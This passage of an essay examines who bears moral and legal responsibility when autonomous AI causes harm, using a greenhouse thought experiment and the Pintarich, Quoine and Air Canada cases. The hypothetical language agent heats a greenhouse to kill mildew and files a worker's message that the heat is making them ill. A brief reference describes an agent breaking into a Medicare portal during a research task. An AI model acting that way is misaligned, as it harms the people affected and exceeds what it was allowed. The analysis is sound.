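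Matthias wrote about machines that learn, but a frozen policy has stopped learning. Its developers can test the same policy that customers will use. It could still cause harm they didn't foresee, because there are too many situations to test them all, even though the policy doesn't change after testing.

### Could the machine take the blame?

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that something can be a moral agent even if we cannot blame it. They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside input, and can change the rules by which it does so. If its actions can do moral good or harm, they consider it a moral agent, even if it has no intentions or feelings. Such an agent is accountable for its actions, but not responsible in the sense that would make praise or blame appropriate.

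Floridi and Sanders use "accountability" to mean that the machine is the source of the harm and the right target for correction. They suggest modifying such a program, disconnecting it from the network or deleting it. These measures could protect the next worker in the greenhouse but wouldn't help the one who has already collapsed. A program also can't explain itself to an official in the way a company has to. This kind of accountability can therefore add to a company's duties but can't replace them.

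In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) asks whether AI systems meet three conditions for moral responsibility proposed by Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent must face a choice between better and worse options, be able to judge which is better, and have the control needed to choose between them. Dai allows that a language model might meet all three when it generates text. But a model that writes that one action is better has not carried out that action, so it may not control the harm that concerns us.

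This objection is weaker for a language agent, which can turn off a heater by writing a command. Dai's other objection still applies. Holding someone responsible usually involves a penalty meant to change their future behaviour, and it is unclear what would count as a penalty for a model. Developers can retrain it, but they would also fix any faulty product.

Dai also discusses the philosopher Charles Taylor's more demanding view of agency, which requires an agent to have purposes of its own. A computer calculates a payroll only because people use it for that. If someone ran the same program to calculate pi, the computer would be calculating pi. Dai doubts that anyone could verify whether an AI system has purposes of its own, and so rejects Taylor's view as a way to assign responsibility. Dai proposes examining the people who build and contribute to the system, and whether they made their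 decisions by a legitimate process.

### Supervisors and people who take risks

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm accepts that some machines are agents, but argues that self-driving cars and military robots act under human supervision and authority rather than alone. People set their goals, watch how they perform, and can stop or change them. To find who is responsible, Nyholm asks who can start, take over or stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, and who is best placed to monitor it. With a self-driving car, this may be the driver if the driver has to stay alert, or the manufacturer if it monitors and updates the car.

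Nyholm's questions apply well to the greenhouse. The grower chose the agent's task and can switch it off, while the developer can see how it behaves in hundreds of other greenhouses. But a person who is officially the supervisor may be unable to supervise. If the agent sends the grower 400 messages a day and the one about the worker is number 317, the grower is still accountable, but it is less clear how much blame they deserve. The developer who designed the agent to send so many messages may deserve more.

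Another reply is that developers who release a system they know to be unpredictable have already accepted the risk. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame the driver for an earlier choice to drink and drive. The law is even stricter with the keeper of a tiger, who generally has to pay damages if it escapes and hurts someone, however good the cage was. Matthias's second premise may strengthen this reply, because a developer who knows that nobody can predict a machine has a reason not to put it where it could hurt people.

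The reply doesn't close every responsibility gap, because some risks are reasonable to take. Suppose a developer tests an agent thoroughly, it prevents far more accidents than it causes, and it then injures someone in a way no expert had foreseen. The developer knew something could go wrong but was right to release the agent. Nobody seems to deserve blame, though a court can still make the developer pay. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. We already accept that a hailstorm can destroy a crop without anyone being at fault. With a machine, it is harder to be sure that nobody was careless, so an investigation is still worthwhile.

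### One harm and four machines

The tests for agency can help such an investigation. Each directs attention to different people who might have foreseen and prevented the harm, though none is a theory of responsibility. Suppose the worker collapses from the heat in each of four versions of the greenhouse.

In the tripwire case, the grower stretched a wire across the door last winter to turn the heater on at full power whenever someone came in. Nobody removed the wire, and the worker trips it in July.

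An installer fixed the greenhouse's thermostat beside a draughty door. The air there stays below 19.5 °C on a cold day, so the heater keeps running while the far end reaches 42 °C.

In the frozen policy case, a company trained a network in a simulated greenhouse and rewarded it for healthy crops. The network learned that an hour at 42 °C kills mildew. The simulation contained no people, and the finished network receives no information about them.

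The grower told the language agent to keep the crops healthy. The agent read online that heat kills mildew and raised the temperature. When the worker wrote that the heat was making them ill, the agent filed the message.

| Machine | Comparison of behaviour | Causal test | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire | Whoever knew the rule and left the wire in place | The grower who laid it | The grower, since the wire has no beliefs worth mentioning |
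| Thermostat | Whoever knew the rule and where the device was | The people who designed and installed it | The installer, who caused its false "belief" that the greenhouse was cold |
| Frozen policy | Whoever could have seen from the records that it put crops first | The company that chose the simulation and the reward | The company, which gave it no way to find out about people |
| Language agent | Whoever could have seen how it treated earlier messages | The developer, and the grower who wrote its instructions | Depends on what it took the worker's message to mean |

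The comparison of behaviour draws attention to whoever held the records. If the network had overheated an empty greenhouse whenever mildew appeared, "it does whatever keeps the crops healthy" would have described it well. Anyone who saw the records could then have asked what it would do with somebody inside. But the comparison doesn't show where the goal came from, so people who rely on it may overlook a developer who never saw the records.

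Kenton and colleagues' causal test leads back to the developer because it treats a frozen policy and the process that created it as one agent. If the simulation had included workers and a penalty for harming them, the network would probably have learned to wait until the greenhouse was empty. But being part of an agent in this technical sense doesn't by itself make a person blameworthy. A creation process may involve hundreds of people, most of whom had no say in what the simulation contained.

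Ward and colleagues' test of intention also applies to the language agent. If somebody had already killed the mildew with a spray, the agent would presumably have left the heater off, so it intended to kill the mildew and not to harm the worker. This would only partly excuse a person, because we blame people who knowingly make someone ill, even if their aim was to save tomatoes.

On the intentional stance, responsibility depends largely on how the agent interpreted the message. If it took the message for an ordinary comment about working conditions, the developer should have tested whether it recognises emergencies. If it understood the danger but gave the crops higher priority, the investigator needs to know who set that priority. Even then, successfully predicting the agent's behaviour from its beliefs and goals doesn't show that the agent itself deserves blame, because a system can have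 beliefs and goals in Dennett's sense without any grasp of right and wrong.

### Pintarich and the letter that recorded no decision

Courts have also considered whether a machine's output was anyone's decision. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the machine was a program that filled in template letters, so its output was close to a triggered response.

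Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement for A$1,156,787.72, including about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, and the office gave the request to an official, Ian Celantano.

The two men spoke by telephone in early December. According to Celantano's notes, he asked Pintarich to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing so he could show it to his bank.

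Celantano typed some details into a template, and a computer system produced and sent the letter. Woellner (2020), in *'It is a bad look'*, explains that he didn't read the final version first because limitations in the office's system prevented it. The letter, dated 8 December, stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January and described this "payout figure" as "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". This was only about A$17,000 more than the tax, so the letter appeared to waive nearly all the interest. Relying on the letter, the bank lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on time.

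The office then told him it was still considering the interest. It later called the letter an error, and in May 2016 it agreed to waive only part of what he owed. Pintarich argued that the office had used its power to waive the interest in December 2014 and couldn't use it again to reach a different result.

Two of the three appeal judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, rejected this. They held that a decision to waive the interest required two things:

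1. Someone had to reach a conclusion through a mental process.
2. An outward act had to express that conclusion.

The judges accepted that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, so there was an outward act. But Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive so much. No other official had considered the request either, so the letter recorded no decision on it.

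The two-part test came from a 1999 case about when a tribunal's decision became final. Nobody in that case doubted that the tribunal member had reached a conclusion, and the dispute was about the outward act. Moshinsky and Derrington accepted that the test might not fit every legal question. They also accepted that people might see the result as unfair, but thought such a situation "unlikely to arise very often".

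Justice Kerr disagreed. He thought the test described how officials usually make decisions, but that the description was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Australian agencies already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and some laws explicitly treated a program's output as the agency's decision. Kerr would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision.

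On that test, the letter was a decision. Celantano's job was to deal with the request, he had the authority to grant it, and he deliberately had the letter sent. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates one thing, receives a typed letter with a different meaning, and signs it without reading it. The official can't later claim he made no decision. Kerr also found it artificial for the tax office to treat the letter's payment arrangement as a real decision while disowning what the letter implied about the interest.

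The majority looked for a mental process in the official rather than the computer, so they did not need to consider whether a machine could decide anything. Oddly, under their test, an agency that automates more of its work can more easily disown its letters, because its officials think less about each one. The person who relied on the letter then bears the loss. Kerr's test avoids this by holding the agency responsible for what it sends out.

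The case leaves open whether Pintarich had a remedy on other grounds. On appeal, his lawyers tried to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. The judges refused to consider these arguments because he had not raised them at trial, where the tax office could have answered them with evidence.

In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, calls this a missed opportunity and cites a count of 29 provisions that allowed computers to make decisions for federal agencies. Although the tax office had won in court, its heads still had to answer to senators for the letter. One of them, Neil Olesen, agreed that the letter did not look good and promised steps to make automated letters reliable.

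### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a contract that two computer systems made while no person was watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98% of the trades that kept its market supplied with offers. B2C2 traded there using software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen.

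Boonen's program based its prices on the best offers on the exchange. Since it couldn't calculate a price from an empty list, he gave it a fallback. If there were too few offers, the program would sell the currency ether for 10 bitcoins per unit, when the market price was about 0.04.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied Quoine's own offers. That program lost contact with other exchanges and stopped trading. Over the next six days the list of offers ran down. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough security for their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was now Boonen's fallback. In 13 trades, it bought about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoins. At the earlier market price, this would have cost about 12 bitcoins.

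Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. One of Quoine's defences was mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and acted unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until they were over, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

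Four of the five judges looked to the programmer's state of mind, because the software was deterministic and could do only what he had set it to do. They asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from that. They considered everything he learned up to the moment of the trades, so a programmer who discovers a mistake and leaves the program running can't avoid responsibility by showing that the original design was innocent.

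Boonen passed this test. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and had thought it unlikely that anyone would accept it. The next morning he sent Quoine an urgent email about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the email showed only what he knew after the trades. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 therefore won its breach of contract claim, but it lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoins in trust.

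Commentators on the trial judgment had objected that no programmer can know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority replied that "programmers are not expected to be prophets", and that it is enough to foresee the type of mistake. One can make the same reply to Matthias, since a developer can foresee a type of harm without foreseeing any particular accident.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have set the trades aside. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and concluded that any such trader would have seen that something had gone badly wrong. He thought it artificial to ask instead what Boonen believed when he wrote the program. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and people who use them don't accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

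The majority explicitly stated their test for deterministic programs and did not extend it to less predictable ones. They remarked that algorithmic trading was changing quickly and that legislation might be more suitable if the law needed a fundamental redesign, but they saw no such need yet. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". According to SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020), an article for technology lawyers, the question had not yet arisen in British courts. It quotes the UK Supreme Court as saying that judges, who already identify the governing mind of a company, "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots".

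This may be difficult with a frozen network. A frozen trading network that always takes its top-rated action gives the same output for the same input, so it is deterministic by the court's definition, but nobody chose its individual responses. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* adds that a deterministic algorithm applies rules that someone programmed in advance, which is true of Boonen's program but not of the network. A judge who asked why the developers wanted a price of 10 bitcoins might learn only that they had rewarded the network for profit.

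A judge could still adapt the majority's question by asking whether the developers knew that the network made much of its profit from other people's errors, and whether they kept it running for that reason. With a language agent, the judge might ask the same of the person who wrote its instructions. Mance's test would need less adaptation, because it depends on what a reasonable trader would think of the result rather than on how the machine produced it.

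### Statutes on machines that act by themselves

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. It applies to any person or company sued over AI that they developed, modified or used. The law defines AI much as the European Union's AI Act does, so it would cover the greenhouse agent but probably not a mechanical thermostat.

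The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The greenhouse agent's developer couldn't escape liability by arguing that the agent made its own decision, but could argue that the grower had disconnected the safety cut-off, or that nobody could have expected an agent to heat an occupied greenhouse to kill mildew. The law therefore still lets defendants argue that an agent's behavior was unpredictable, which is close to Matthias's argument.

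The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, goes further. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even if they were not careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. The directive's introduction adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This liability is similar to the tiger keeper's but milder, because the injured person still has to show that the product was defective.

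### Employers and their employees

The law on employees suggests that an owner is not less responsible for a machine just because the machine makes its own choices. A courier chooses which road to take and how fast to drive. If the courier carelessly knocks down a cyclist while delivering a parcel, the cyclist can generally sue both the courier and the company. The company is liable even though the courier made those choices, and even if it hired and trained the courier well, because the courier was doing the company's work.

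In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a grieving passenger after the chatbot on the airline's website gave the passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected this argument. It didn't need to decide whether the chatbot had chosen its words, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

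Two people who push a car off a cliff together are each fully to blame, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided between them. Similarly, a grower who tells an assistant to save the crops at any cost is to blame for the result, even if the assistant also deserves blame for ignoring a sick worker. The grower's instruction is just as reckless when given to a language agent.

An employer isn't liable for everything an employee does. If the courier drives off to visit a friend and has an accident, the company may not have to pay, because the courier was pursuing a private purpose. It is hard to find a clear equivalent of a private purpose for a language agent. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal exceeded what anyone should have allowed, but it was working on a research task at the time. A court that used the comparison would probably ask how closely the break-in was connected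 to that task.

The comparison also fails because a courier can apologise, lose a driving licence and pay damages, while a machine has no money and, if Keshet is right, can't commit itself to anything. When a company replaces its courier with a delivery robot, the injured cyclist loses one of the two parties they could have sued, which is a reason to hold the company to at least the same standard as before.

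An agent's ability to choose well can still affect how much blame its user deserves. A grower who has seen an agent respond correctly to 500 emergency messages has some reason to trust it with the next one, and deserves less blame if it fails than a grower who never tested it. The first grower is excused by the evidence of those 500 messages, and someone who relied on a smoke alarm with a similar record would have the same excuse.
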